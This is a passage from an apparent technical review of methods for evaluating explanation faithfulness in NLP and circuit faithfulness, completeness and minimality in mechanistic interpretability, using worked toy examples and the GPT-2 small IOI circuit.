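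This is the most convincing remedy, but only someone who trains the model can use it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes it in its definition of faithfulness. Word scores count as faithful only if they predict the effects of changing the input, within some tolerance, and the model has been trained on inputs changed in that way. An ordinary classifier fails the second condition, however well its scores predict those effects.

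Another approach leaves the model unchanged and erases words only partially. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) proposes zeroing a random portion of the numbers in each word's vector. Words scored as more important keep more of their numbers in the sufficiency test and lose more in the comprehensiveness test. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a bias in this approach. If two methods rank the words identically, but the first method's scores average 0.6 and the second's average 0.3, the first keeps about twice as much of the text in the sufficiency test. It may therefore do better merely because the model receives more input.

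Huang and Chan's correction raises each method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the words. When they compared methods on Llama and Mistral language models, none dominated on the corrected sufficiency measure, but a method they proposed did well on comprehensiveness. The correction makes the comparison fairer, but the inputs are no more familiar to the model. In Huang and Chan's version, each random draw either keeps a word's whole vector or sets it to zero. Hase and colleagues found in experiments on older models that using zero vectors was one of the more disruptive techniques.

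*From Plausible to Actionable* warns that large language models may answer from stored knowledge instead of the given text. If a passage mentions that Paris is the capital of France, a model asked for the capital will probably still answer correctly when "Paris" is masked. An erasure test would then count "Paris" as an unfaithful highlight. That may be correct, but the model could also have read the answer in the passage and used memory only when the word was missing. The paper adds that unnatural text can cause unwanted behaviour such as a refusal to answer, which would change the output for reasons unrelated to the erased word.

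In 2024, Lyu and colleagues judged that NLP had no perfect fix for the weaknesses of erasure tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that conclusions about faithfulness can vary across tasks and models, and still calls the matter "an open validation problem".

### When measures of faithfulness disagree

Even if a model handled erased text perfectly, sufficiency and comprehensiveness could favour different explanations. Suppose, in another invented example, that a model starts from a probability of 0.5, adds 0.3 if a review contains "superb" or "wonderful" or both, and adds 0.1 if it contains "funny". A review with all three words scores 0.9. The highlight "superb" has a sufficiency of 0.1, because the word alone gives 0.8, but a comprehensiveness of 0, because "wonderful" still adds the 0.3 when "superb" is erased. The highlight "funny" has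 a sufficiency of 0.3 and a comprehensiveness of 0.1. So "superb" is the more faithful highlight by sufficiency, and "funny" is the more faithful by comprehensiveness.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between any two of three common measures. The third, infidelity, uses an explanation's word scores to predict how much the output will change when the input changes, and averages the squared errors. They argue that the measures share one general idea of faithfulness but differ in what they take the explanation to imply about the model, which altered inputs they treat as relevant to that implication, and how they combine the results. On this view, two measures can disagree without either being faulty.

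The choice must then be based on how the explanation will be used. American lenders that refuse someone credit must send a notice giving the "principal reasons" for the decision. Shanklin and colleagues examine these notices and reconstruct the test implicit in one bank's proposed procedure for selecting the reasons. They find that the setting justifies some of its choices but leaves others open. An applicant who hopes to succeed next time would presumably want to know which factors, if changed, would alter the decision, and comprehensiveness comes closer to measuring this than sufficiency does.

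Comparing scores between models is riskier still. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, demonstrate this with two models simple enough for the true explanation to be known. Each adds up four inputs, all equal to 1, with these weights:

- model 1: 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4
- model 2: 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2

Each model's weights are a perfectly faithful explanation of it. To compute comprehensiveness, Edin and colleagues remove the inputs from most to least important and average the resulting drops in the model's output. The drops for model 1 are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, averaging 0.75. The drops for model 2 are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, averaging 0.90. Model 2 scores better only because it depends mostly on one input.

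The same thing happens in real networks. On short restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, the highest comprehensiveness that any ranking of the words could achieve averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 is nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences and journals that had compared such scores across models. They propose rescaling each score so that 0 is the lowest value possible for that model and text and 1 is the highest. Rescaling hardly changed the rankings of explanation methods within a single model (the correlation between old and new rankings was at least 0.81), but it sometimes changed the rankings of models a great deal, with a correlation as low as 0.25 on news articles. Comparisons of methods on one model are therefore mostly still valid, but claims that one model is easier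 to explain faithfully than another need checking.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness belong to one family of tests, those based on erasure. Lyu and colleagues complain that researchers typically measure faithfulness in only one way, which makes results from different studies incompatible. They recommend using more than one kind of test. Instead of erasure, they favour checking properties that any faithful explanation must have (for example, it should change when someone randomises the model's weights), using the explanation to predict the model's decisions, and planting a known cue in the data. Showing that one measure is better than another is difficult. Researchers have checked whether a measure ranks reasonably faithful explanations above random ones, but Lyu and colleagues observe that this requires already knowing which explanations are faithful, which would make the measure unnecessary.

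### Whether the two criteria conflict in practice

DeYoung and colleagues scored the same explanations on both criteria. Their methods included attention weights and LIME, which repeatedly erases parts of a text, records the model's predictions and fits a simple model to them. On film reviews, attention agreed better with the human markings (0.417 for attention, 0.280 for LIME and 0.259 for random scores), but LIME had the higher comprehensiveness (0.187 for LIME, 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores). They took this as a sign that attention may be plausible without being faithful.

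With the same type of model on four other datasets, attention again led on agreement and trailed on comprehensiveness in two, while LIME led on both measures in the other two. LIME's lead on comprehensiveness is somewhat suspect, since LIME computes its scores by erasing words and comprehensiveness is also measured by erasing words. Lyu and colleagues argue more generally that an erasure test implicitly treats an erasure-based explanation as the truth.

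In *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, Lu and Ma (2024) applied six explanation methods to BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, identifying what a user's request is for, and sorting newsgroup posts by topic. They measured faithfulness by sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a related score. For plausibility, they compared each method's ranking of the words with a ranking by GPT-4, which stood in for a human expert. In an initial check on samples of 74 to 86 texts, GPT-4's rankings correlated with those of one NLP researcher at between 0.71 and 0.86.

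LIME and the Shapley value, which averages a word's effect over every order in which the words could be added, were generally the most faithful methods. On the two tasks with short texts, their top four words also overlapped with GPT-4's by more than 60 per cent. Lu and Ma conclude that the two criteria can be complementary, but the overlap is only a little evidence of agreement. These texts averaged only seven to nine words, so four words picked at random would match about half of GPT-4's choices. Over the full rankings, the correlation with GPT-4 was weak.

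GPT-4 made its own rankings from only the text and the predicted label, without access to the classifiers, yet its highlights scored better than four of the six methods on newsgroup posts. For BERT, their comprehensiveness was 0.58, compared with 0.44 for attention weights and 0.89 for the Shapley value. Lyu and colleagues imagined an extreme case in which someone asks people which words they would rely on, then presents the answer as an explanation of the model. They considered this explanation completely plausible and completely unfaithful, because it describes only how people reason. GPT-4's highlights come close to this case, but they still did well on an erasure test.

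The likely reason is that these classifiers depend on many of the same words as people do, so a plausible explanation will often be faithful too, and scores on the two criteria will rise together. The scores should diverge when a model depends on something people would not think of, such as the "but" in the invented review. A test set of ordinary texts may contain few such cases, so a high average correlation would be weak evidence that the criteria agree on the predictions that most need explaining.

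## Faithfulness, completeness and minimality of circuits

Researchers test a circuit by ablating parts of the model instead of erasing words from its input. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how one language model chooses between two names, then proposed faithfulness, completeness and minimality as criteria for checking their account. Later tests of circuits followed this approach.

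### How GPT-2 small picks a name

Wang and colleagues called the task indirect object identification (IOI). In the sentence about John buying flowers for Mary, the missing word, "Mary", is the indirect object, and the subject, "John", appears twice. The researchers generated sentences of this kind from 15 templates and gave them to GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Over 100,000 examples, the right name's logit exceeded the other name's by an average of 3.56 and was higher 99.3 per cent of the time.

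One simple way to solve the task is to find all the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that GPT-2 small does roughly this, using 26 of its 144 heads. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use that signal to turn the attention of later heads away from "John". Name mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Previous token heads and induction heads provide a second way to detect the repetition. Two "negative" name mover heads instead lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads hedge the model's predictions, which reduces its training loss when it is wrong.

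They found the circuit by working backwards from the output. They replaced the signal that a single head sends to a chosen later component with the signal it would send for a sentence with three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell sharply, the connection mattered. This revealed the name movers, and the same method then revealed the heads that influence them, and so on towards the input.

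The explanation covers only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left every MLP layer running when they tested the circuit, although the model needs these layers for the task. When they ablated all the MLP layers after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1. Their criteria can therefore show that they found the right heads, but not that those heads perform the task alone.

Wang and colleagues also used their account to predict a failure. If the model discards repeated names, then repeating "Mary" should confuse it. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. This is good evidence that the model relies on detecting duplicates, though they admit that someone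 could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

### The backup heads

The circuit contained several heads of each type, which suggested that the model had spare copies. Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads at once to check for copies they had missed. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Heads that had contributed little before were now writing the correct name to the output.

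Wang and colleagues added the eight strongest of these heads to the circuit as backup name mover heads, using a cut-off they call arbitrary. Only four of the eight closely resembled the original name movers. Two copied both names equally, and the other two attended mainly to "John". Part of the recovery came from the negative heads, which became less negative. Wang and colleagues guessed that the recovery was due to dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them, but they did not test this.

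A circuit without the backup heads could match the model almost perfectly on ordinary sentences, so a faithfulness test would not reveal that they were missing. Wang and colleagues introduced completeness to detect such omissions.

Whether a circuit should include backup heads depends on what the explanation is for. These heads do almost nothing until another head fails, so they are arguably not part of how the model produces its answer, and an explanation that only has to describe an ordinary run can omit them. However, researchers often study circuits in order to change a model's behaviour, and someone who disabled the name movers to stop GPT-2 small from naming people would need to know about the backups.

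### The definitions, with a toy model

Let M be the whole model and C the circuit, and let F(C) be the mean logit difference when everything outside C is ablated. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, averaging each head's activation over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. The criteria are:

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every subset K of C.
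- Minimality: for every node v in C, there should be some set K of other nodes in C that makes |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| large.

Completeness means that the circuit and the model still perform similarly after the same heads are removed from both. Minimality means that every head in the circuit affects its performance, at least once certain other heads are removed.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the definitions with an imaginary model that consists of two identical chains of components, C1 and C2, and succeeds if either chain works. Suppose the logit difference is 4 if at least one chain works and 0 if neither does, and removing any node breaks its chain.

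If the proposed circuit is C1 alone, F(C1) and F(M) are both 4, so the gap is 0 and C1 is perfectly faithful. We can test completeness by setting K to all of C1. Removing K from the circuit leaves nothing, which scores 0, but removing it from the model leaves C2, which still scores 4. The incompleteness score is |0 − 4| = 4, so C1 is badly incomplete.

If the circuit instead includes both chains, it is complete, but its minimality is harder to see. Removing a single node v from C1 breaks that chain but leaves the score at 4, because C2 still works. If K, the whole of C2, is removed first, the score is still 4, and removing v as well lowers it to 0. The minimality score for v is therefore 4, so v is needed. This is why the definition allows other nodes to be removed first.

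| Proposed circuit | Faithfulness gap | Worst incompleteness | Minimality score of the least necessary node |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| C1 and C2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| C1, C2 and an idle node | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C1 is both faithful and minimal, so a small circuit in which every part is necessary may still be only half of the mechanism. The entire model is always a faithful and complete circuit, because comparing it with itself gives a gap of 0 for any K, so only minimality rules it out.

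The OR is also a problem for the automated methods that now find most circuits. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) analyses methods that ablate parts of a working model and look for a change in the output. A method that estimates each part's effect separately with a linear approximation finds no part of the OR, because neither chain seems to matter on its own. A greedy search, which removes parts permanently as it goes, can drop one chain but then has to keep the other, so it recovers only part of the OR. Methods that start from a corrupted run and restore parts can recover an OR in full but have trouble with an AND, because restoring one of two required inputs has no effect. Many methods are therefore likely to return a circuit like C1, which would get a perfect score for faithfulness.

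### How the IOI circuit scored

The 26-head circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.46, the difference between its score and the full model's score of 3.56. It therefore recovered 87 per cent of the model's performance, though this figure depends on how the other heads are ablated.

Completeness was harder to test, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random sets of heads, then whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers, and found small incompleteness scores in both cases. They then built sets one head at a time, searching for the worst scores, and found some as high as 3.09. That is 87 per cent of the original logit difference (the match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence). With those heads removed, the circuit and the model differed by nearly as much as a model that can do the task differs from one that gives both names equal logits.

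The circuit therefore fails the criterion as Wang and colleagues defined it, because the score has to be small for every subset. They couldn't tell from the failures what the circuit is missing. One of the failing sets combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head, and they could find no meaningful pattern in such mixtures.

To test minimality, Wang and colleagues had to find, for each head, a suitable set K of other heads to remove first. With three of the four S-inhibition heads removed, for example, the circuit scored 1.01, and removing the last one (head 10 in layer 8) reduced this to 0.24. The change of 0.77 is 22 per cent of the model's logit difference, so the head clearly matters. The weakest backup heads changed the score by only 0.04, or about 1 per cent. Wang and colleagues accepted this as enough, but the definition does not specify how large a change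 has to be. It also counts changes in either direction. With one negative head already removed, removing the other raised the score from 3.13 to 4.07, so that head passes the test of minimality even though the circuit performs better without it.

Wang and colleagues compared the full circuit with a naive version that had half as many heads and no backup or negative heads. The naive circuit's faithfulness gap was only 0.1, better than the full circuit's, probably because it omits the negative heads, which lower the full circuit's score. Completeness tests only partly distinguished the two circuits. When random sets or whole classes of heads were removed from both the model and the naive circuit, the model performed much better than the circuit, which showed that the circuit was incomplete. But in a deliberate search for the worst removals, both circuits had similarly large incompleteness scores.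 The extra heads therefore made the full circuit more robust to typical removals but did not improve it much in the worst case.

### A cheaper formula for completeness

Few researchers can search for the worst subset every time they find a circuit, especially when its parts are hundreds of neurons instead of 26 heads. Many now use a simpler formula from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They studied how Pythia-70M, a small language model, makes verbs agree with their subjects, as when "The athlete that the managers like" should continue with "does" and not "do". Their circuits consisted of features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break activations down into a large number of components, few of them active at once. They measured faithfulness as the share of the model's performance that the circuit recovers:

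circuit faithfulness = [F(C) − F(∅)] / [F(M) − F(∅)]

Here ∅ is the empty circuit, so F(∅) is the score when everything is ablated. For completeness, they applied the same formula to the rest of the model:

completeness = [F(M without C) − F(∅)] / [F(M) − F(∅)]

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) restates both formulas, and *RelP* (2025), which presents a method for finding circuits, reports both scores. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The name "completeness" is misleading, as "sufficiency" is in NLP, because a high score means that the circuit is incomplete.

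This ratio form covers a single case of the original criterion. If K is the whole circuit, then C without K is the empty circuit, and Wang and colleagues' incompleteness score becomes:

|F(∅) − F(M without C)|

Dividing this by F(M) − F(∅) gives the ratio form, apart from the sign. For the IOI circuit, it would test one of 67 million subsets.

In the toy model with two chains, that subset is the right one to test, because removing C1 leaves C2 working and the ratio is (4 − 0)/(4 − 0) = 1, the worst possible score. But suppose a model has one detector, A, which feeds two copying components, B1 and B2, and either copier is enough for a score of 4. A proposed circuit of A and B1 has a faithfulness of 1. Removing A and B1 leaves B2 with nothing to copy, so the model's score falls to 0 and the completeness ratio is 0, the best possible score, even though the circuit omits B2. The all-subsets form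 exposes the omission when K is B1 alone, because removing B1 reduces the circuit's score to 0, while B2 keeps the model's score at 4.

GPT-2 small seems to be in much the same situation. When Wang and colleagues removed the four S-inhibition heads from their circuit, its score fell to 0.24 even though it still had all the name movers and backup heads, so the backups evidently depend on the same earlier heads as the name movers. The naive circuit includes the S-inhibition heads but not the backups, so it would probably have scored as nearly complete under the ratio form, even though the backups were what led Wang and colleagues to propose the criterion.

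A low ratio shows that the circuit contains something the model needs, so the ratio tests necessity, much as comprehensiveness does for highlighted words. A few components can be enough to pass. Marks and colleagues found that ablating only a few features eliminated the model's performance on the task, but recovering most of that performance took many more, though still fewer than 100. They limited the circuit they examined in detail, for sentences with a relative clause, to 86 features and error terms to keep the labelling manageable, and its faithfulness was only 0.21.

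The two ratios are still useful for comparing circuits of different sizes. Marks and colleagues reported that circuits of individual neurons needed about 1,500 neurons to recover half of the performance, which suggested that neurons were a poor unit for circuits. Arora and colleagues traced much of this disadvantage to the choice of neurons. They used the activations inside the MLP layers instead of the layers' outputs, as earlier work had, and this made circuits in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller. With a better method of estimating which neurons mattered, about 200 were enough for near-perfect scores on both ratios.

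Some researchers look for backups directly. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the connections of the circuits for the concept of animacy in four models, then ran the same circuit search on what was left and found almost nothing in any of them. This is evidence against a second, independent circuit like C2 in the toy model. The paper acknowledges that a backup could be too spread out for the search to find, or could require a different dataset or objective. The check also has the same weakness as the ratio form. Because it removes the whole circuit at once, it would also disable a backup that shares the circuit's early stages.

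### Comparing circuits with chance

Wang and colleagues had no standard for deciding whether a gap of 0.46 was small or a change of 1 per cent was large. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced such judgements with statistical tests, which they applied to six circuits. Two were synthetic: a compiler had turned short programs into transformers, so the true circuit was known. The other four came from trained models and included the IOI circuit. Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

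- Equivalence: the circuit and the model should outperform each other about equally often across inputs.
- Independence: once the circuit has been ablated, the remaining model's score on an input should carry no information about the full model's score on it.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a connection that does nothing. To see how much the removal of a useless connection changes the score, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and then cut them.

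The synthetic circuits passed all three tests. An induction circuit in a two-layer model passed the independence and minimality tests, and a circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions passed the minimality test. The IOI circuit failed all three, as did the circuit GPT-2 small uses to pick a year later than a given one.

The IOI circuit outperformed the model on 24 per cent of inputs, whereas an equivalent circuit would do so on about half. Equivalence is a strange standard, because it depends only on which of the two scores higher on each input and ignores the size of the gap. A circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every input would fail completely, while one that scored 2 points too high on half the inputs and 2 points too low on the rest would pass. The IOI circuit's failure therefore does not contradict the figure of 87 per cent, which measures the size of the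 average gap.

The failure on independence is more informative because it means that ablating the IOI circuit leaves some of the relevant information in the model. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' own finding that the circuit is incomplete. A pass would be weaker evidence, since Shi and colleagues did not study how often the test misses a real dependence.

This result on minimality may be compatible with Wang and colleagues' claim that every head matters, because the two studies tested different things. Shi and colleagues removed connections from the otherwise intact circuit, and could remove about 20 per cent of those in the IOI circuit and about half of those in the circuit for years with little effect on faithfulness. Wang and colleagues tested whole heads, which can matter even if some of their connections do not, and they could remove other heads first. In the toy model with two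 chains, cutting one connection would change nothing because the other chain would still work. Shi and colleagues' test would therefore reject the circuit containing both chains, which is the right circuit by Wang and colleagues' criteria. If a model has backups, no circuit can satisfy both the original completeness criterion and Shi and colleagues' version of minimality.

Shi and colleagues also devised two easier tests, which compare a circuit with random ones. One, which they call sufficiency, requires the circuit to be more faithful than most random circuits. The IOI circuit did significantly better than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model. This rules out luck but is less impressive than it sounds, because a large random circuit can fail just by lacking a few essential connections.

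A circuit passes the test of partial necessity if ablating it does more damage than ablating a random part of the model. All four circuits from trained models passed when the random parts came from outside the circuit, but the results were mixed when they came from anywhere in the model. With resample ablation, though not with zero ablation, ablating the IOI circuit or the circuit for years did more damage than ablating the entire model. The ratio form of completeness treats the fully ablated model as the lowest point on the scale, so such a circuit could presumably score below 0, and it is not clear what this better-than-perfect score would mean. Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage done by removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

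### The same names for different tests

By 2026, the same name could refer to different tests. Arora and colleagues cite both Wang and colleagues and Marks and colleagues for their two measures, but Wang and colleagues required a comparison for every subset, while the ratio form uses only one. Arora and colleagues also use "completeness" for an unrelated property, that a method's importance scores add up to the same total in every layer.

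"Sufficiency" has become hard to separate from faithfulness. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) lists both as things to evaluate in its diagram of automated circuit discovery. It explains that researchers test sufficiency by restoring a component's normal activation in a run on corrupted input. Running a circuit with everything else ablated does much the same for all of the circuit's components at once, so what Wang and colleagues called faithfulness already tests sufficiency in this sense.

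The most confusing change is in Zhao (2026), *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, which uses "completeness" for almost exactly what Wang and colleagues called faithfulness. Zhao's "completeness test" replaces everything outside an explanation with values from a baseline distribution and checks whether the model still performs well. In the toy model, C1 passes this test with a perfect score, although Wang and colleagues invented that model to show how a circuit like C1 can be incomplete. Zhao makes this change because the monograph reserves "faithfulness" for whether an explanation tracks the computation the model uses, which is close to the general sense in NLP.

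| What researchers do | Wang and colleagues | Marks and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Zhao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate everything outside the circuit | faithfulness | faithfulness | equivalence, sufficiency | completeness |
| Ablate the whole circuit | one case of completeness | completeness | independence, partial necessity | – |
| Ablate the same parts in the circuit and the model | completeness | – | – | – |
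| Remove single parts from the circuit | minimality | – | minimality | – |

Shi and colleagues define "minimality" in their introduction as having no redundant connections, but later as being "as small as possible". In the toy model, C1 is smaller than the circuit with both chains, so a preference for small circuits favours C1, which is incomplete. Zhao warns that a minimal explanation may omit variables that matter only on rare inputs, and considers this potentially more serious for safety than including a few redundant variables, because an explanation of average behaviour can miss a pathway active only on unusual or adversarial prompts.

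## How the choice of ablation changes a circuit's faithfulness score

Wang and colleagues obtained the IOI circuit's faithfulness score of 87 per cent by using mean ablation on whole heads and letting each head in the circuit run only at the token positions where they thought it mattered. When Miller and colleagues repeated the test with changes that most researchers would consider minor, the score changed a lot.

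### Six choices in one experiment

Miller and colleagues describe an ablation test by six choices:

- Granularity: the size of the parts. A circuit can consist of whole layers, of attention heads and MLP layers, of single neurons, or of features from a sparse autoencoder.
- Component type: whether the researcher ablates nodes, edges or whole paths from input to output.
- Replacement value: zero, mean or resample ablation, or the activation that results from adding random noise to the token vectors.
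- Token positions: whether the test follows the positions that the circuit specifies. A circuit may claim that a head matters only at the second "John", for example.
- Direction: whether the researcher starts from an ordinary run and destroys information, or starts from a run on an altered input and restores it.
- Set: whether the researcher changes the circuit or everything outside it.

Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what just one of them receives. Ablating paths is more precise still but often impractical, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

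The last two choices combine into four experiments:

| Starting input | What the researcher changes | Expected result for a good circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | replaces the circuit's activations | performance collapses |
| ordinary | replaces everything else | performance survives |
| altered | restores the circuit's activations | performance returns |
| altered | restores everything else | performance stays poor |

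Researchers have used two different experiments as evidence that a circuit is faithful. One replaces every connection outside the circuit in an ordinary run and checks whether the model still performs well. The other restores the outputs of the circuit's heads in an altered run and checks whether performance recovers. In the second experiment, every later component receives the restored outputs, including components outside the circuit, so information can reach the model's output through connections that the circuit leaves out. The first experiment prevents this by replacing those connections.

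Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

### What the changes did to the IOI score

On the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues varied three of the six choices: component type, replacement value and token positions. They measured the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the full model's, and also varied some details of this calculation. A score above 100 per cent means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the model does.

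| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| ablate edges instead of whole heads | much higher |
| resample instead of using averages | lower |
| ablate at every token position | lower |
| use more sentences to compute the averages | higher |
| use only sentences like "John and Mary … John", not "Mary and John … John" | higher |
| compute a percentage for each sentence, then average | much higher |

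The difference between resampling and averages was statistically significant for heads but not for edges.

Ablating edges at the specified positions gave a median well above 100 per cent. This result is awkward because that version of the test fits the original claim best. Wang and colleagues had described particular edges between heads at particular positions, but tested whole heads. A faithful circuit should match the model, so a score above 100 per cent is also an error. The ablated edges must, on balance, have weakened the model's preference for the right name, so the circuit leaves out something that affects the answer. Miller and colleagues suggest that Wang and colleagues would have trusted their circuit much less if they had seen such scores, and might have chosen different edges.

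The same changes can affect other circuits differently. The Python documentation circuit scored low when the test limited it to the specified positions, which suggests that the circuit is important at positions its discoverers left out.

A third circuit, in the model Pythia-2.8B, recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When the entire model was mean-ablated, its accuracy was about 33 per cent, as expected from guessing. With resample ablation, both the fully ablated model and the circuit scored 0. The replacement activations came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, so they added evidence for a wrong answer as well as removing evidence for the right one. The researchers who found the circuit wanted only to locate where the model recalls the fact, so the circuit's failure doesn't refute them. Still, the same percentage can be good or bad depending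 on the replacement activations, because they also change the fully ablated model's score.

### Averaging over sentences

The order of averaging matters because a percentage depends on the size of the number it is a percentage of. Take two sentences with invented logit differences:

| | Full model | Circuit | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Sentence 2 | 1 | 2 | 200% |
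| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 | 137.5% |

Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences and then divided, which here gives 2.5/2.5, or 100 per cent. Computing the percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives 137.5 per cent. The circuit is wrong by 1 on both sentences. The first method hides this because the errors cancel, and the second exaggerates the error on sentence 2 because the model's logit difference there is small. Averaging the sizes of the errors would give 1, which describes the circuit better than either percentage.

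Errors also cancel in the real IOI data. Miller and colleagues found that scores for the middle half of the sentences could span as much as 50 percentage points, and that a few sentences scored in the tens of thousands of per cent. These extremes probably come from sentences on which the full model has almost no preference. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the circuit scores 20,000 per cent. The wide spread among typical sentences is harder to dismiss, because a circuit that performs the model's computation should match the model on each sentence, not only on average. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the worst cases too.

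### When the right circuit depends on the ablation

A trained model has no known correct circuit to check against, so the varying scores could result from a faulty circuit. Miller and colleagues therefore used a tiny transformer compiled from a short program, whose workings they knew exactly. At each position, the model outputs the share of letters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

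One connection runs from the input directly to the attention head in the second layer. The program uses it only to tell the head the position of each letter. Whether this connection belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation:

- With zero ablation, the positions disappear and the model fails, so the circuit must include the connection.
- With resample ablation, the replacement comes from another input, such as z, w, w, y, x. The letters differ but the positions are still first, second, third and so on, so the head receives the same positional information as before. Cutting the connection changes nothing, and the circuit can omit it.

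This had already affected a comparison of search methods. An earlier study tested three automatic methods on the model, all of which used resampling or an approximation of it, but it counted the positional connection as part of the correct circuit, so the methods appeared to fail. Miller and colleagues excluded the connection from the correct circuit and adapted two of the methods to assess individual edges. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly.

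They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. If reading positions is part of the task, the larger circuit is right, and otherwise the smaller one is. By the same reasoning, they say researchers studying IOI should use zero ablation if they want to include the mechanism that decides to output a name, and mean ablation if they want only the choice between names.

The compiled model supports this conclusion well, but the advice about zero ablation is less convincing for trained models. Zeroing a component also removes constant signals that may only keep later activations in their normal range. A circuit must include these signals to remain faithful under zero ablation, so it would describe a different task from the one researchers meant to study.

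### Whole components or single connections

The choice between nodes and edges also matters for circuits that automatic methods find. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied five Pythia models on a copying task, in which a sequence such as A B C D … A B C should continue with D. They used a search method called ACDC, which goes through connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output. They ran it on five sets of tokens that differed in how common their tokens were, then took the connections that ACDC kept for all five sets and tested this shared core in two ways.

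The lenient test kept every outgoing connection of every component with at least one connection in the core. The strict test kept only the connections in the core. Across the five models, the core's accuracy ranged from 0.51 to 0.99 on the lenient test and from 0.12 to 0.62 on the strict one. The gap was 0.22 in the smallest model and 0.85 in the largest. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that most circuit studies use the lenient kind of test, so published scores may partly reflect connections that the circuit diagram omits.

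The gap would be smaller for complete circuits. In the four larger models, these circuits recovered at least 80 per cent of the model's accuracy even on the strict test, which leaves little room for the lenient test to inflate their scores. The core is only part of each circuit, so the lenient test could add back many connections the core lacked.

Miller and colleagues found the opposite effect on the IOI circuit, where ablating edges raised the score. The two results are compatible because they use different metrics. Accuracy measures only whether the circuit's top answer is right, and cutting necessary connections lowers it. A logit difference can also rise if the cut connection made the right answer less likely. Ablating edges is a more exact test of a diagram made of edges, but it doesn't always give a lower score.

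The replacement value has no consistent effect either. With resampling, the complete copying circuits in the four larger models had average accuracies of 0.88 to 0.96. With mean ablation, accuracy was between 0.14 and 0.68 across the five models, and with zero ablation, accuracy in the larger models fell to near chance. For IOI, mean ablation gave higher scores than resampling. One possible reason for the difference is that ACDC selected the copying circuits using resampling, so they contained only what they needed to pass that test.

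### A better circuit with a lower score

Researchers use faithfulness scores to judge individual circuits and to choose among them. Scores that are too high or too low might still rank circuits correctly. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do.

They compared only circuits of equal size, since a larger circuit may do better just because it keeps more of the model. They made these circuits by replacing some parts of published ones with the same number of parts from elsewhere in the model. The IOI circuit has 963 connections in their version, so changing 20 per cent of it meant swapping 193. They produced up to 30 variants at each level, from a single swap to 75 per cent of the circuit. They did the same with ten small models built to contain known circuits.

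Each circuit then received two scores:

- Its faithfulness score measured how closely its probabilities for the possible outputs matched the model's on 100 prompts. The main measure was KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.
- Its held-out agreement measured how often its answer matched the model's on 100 other prompts, even if the model was wrong. This test always used resample ablation. (For one task, which asks for a year later than a given one, they instead checked whether the circuit's answer was a later year.)

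A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the lower agreement has the higher faithfulness score. With resampling, this happened in 4.4 to 7.8 per cent of pairs of edited circuits on the four tasks from ordinary language models. It was more common among circuits that automatic methods had found for the same tasks:

| Search method | Misranked with resampling | Average agreement lost (percentage points) | Misranked with mean ablation | Misranked with zero ablation |
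|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 | 25.2% | 39.9% |
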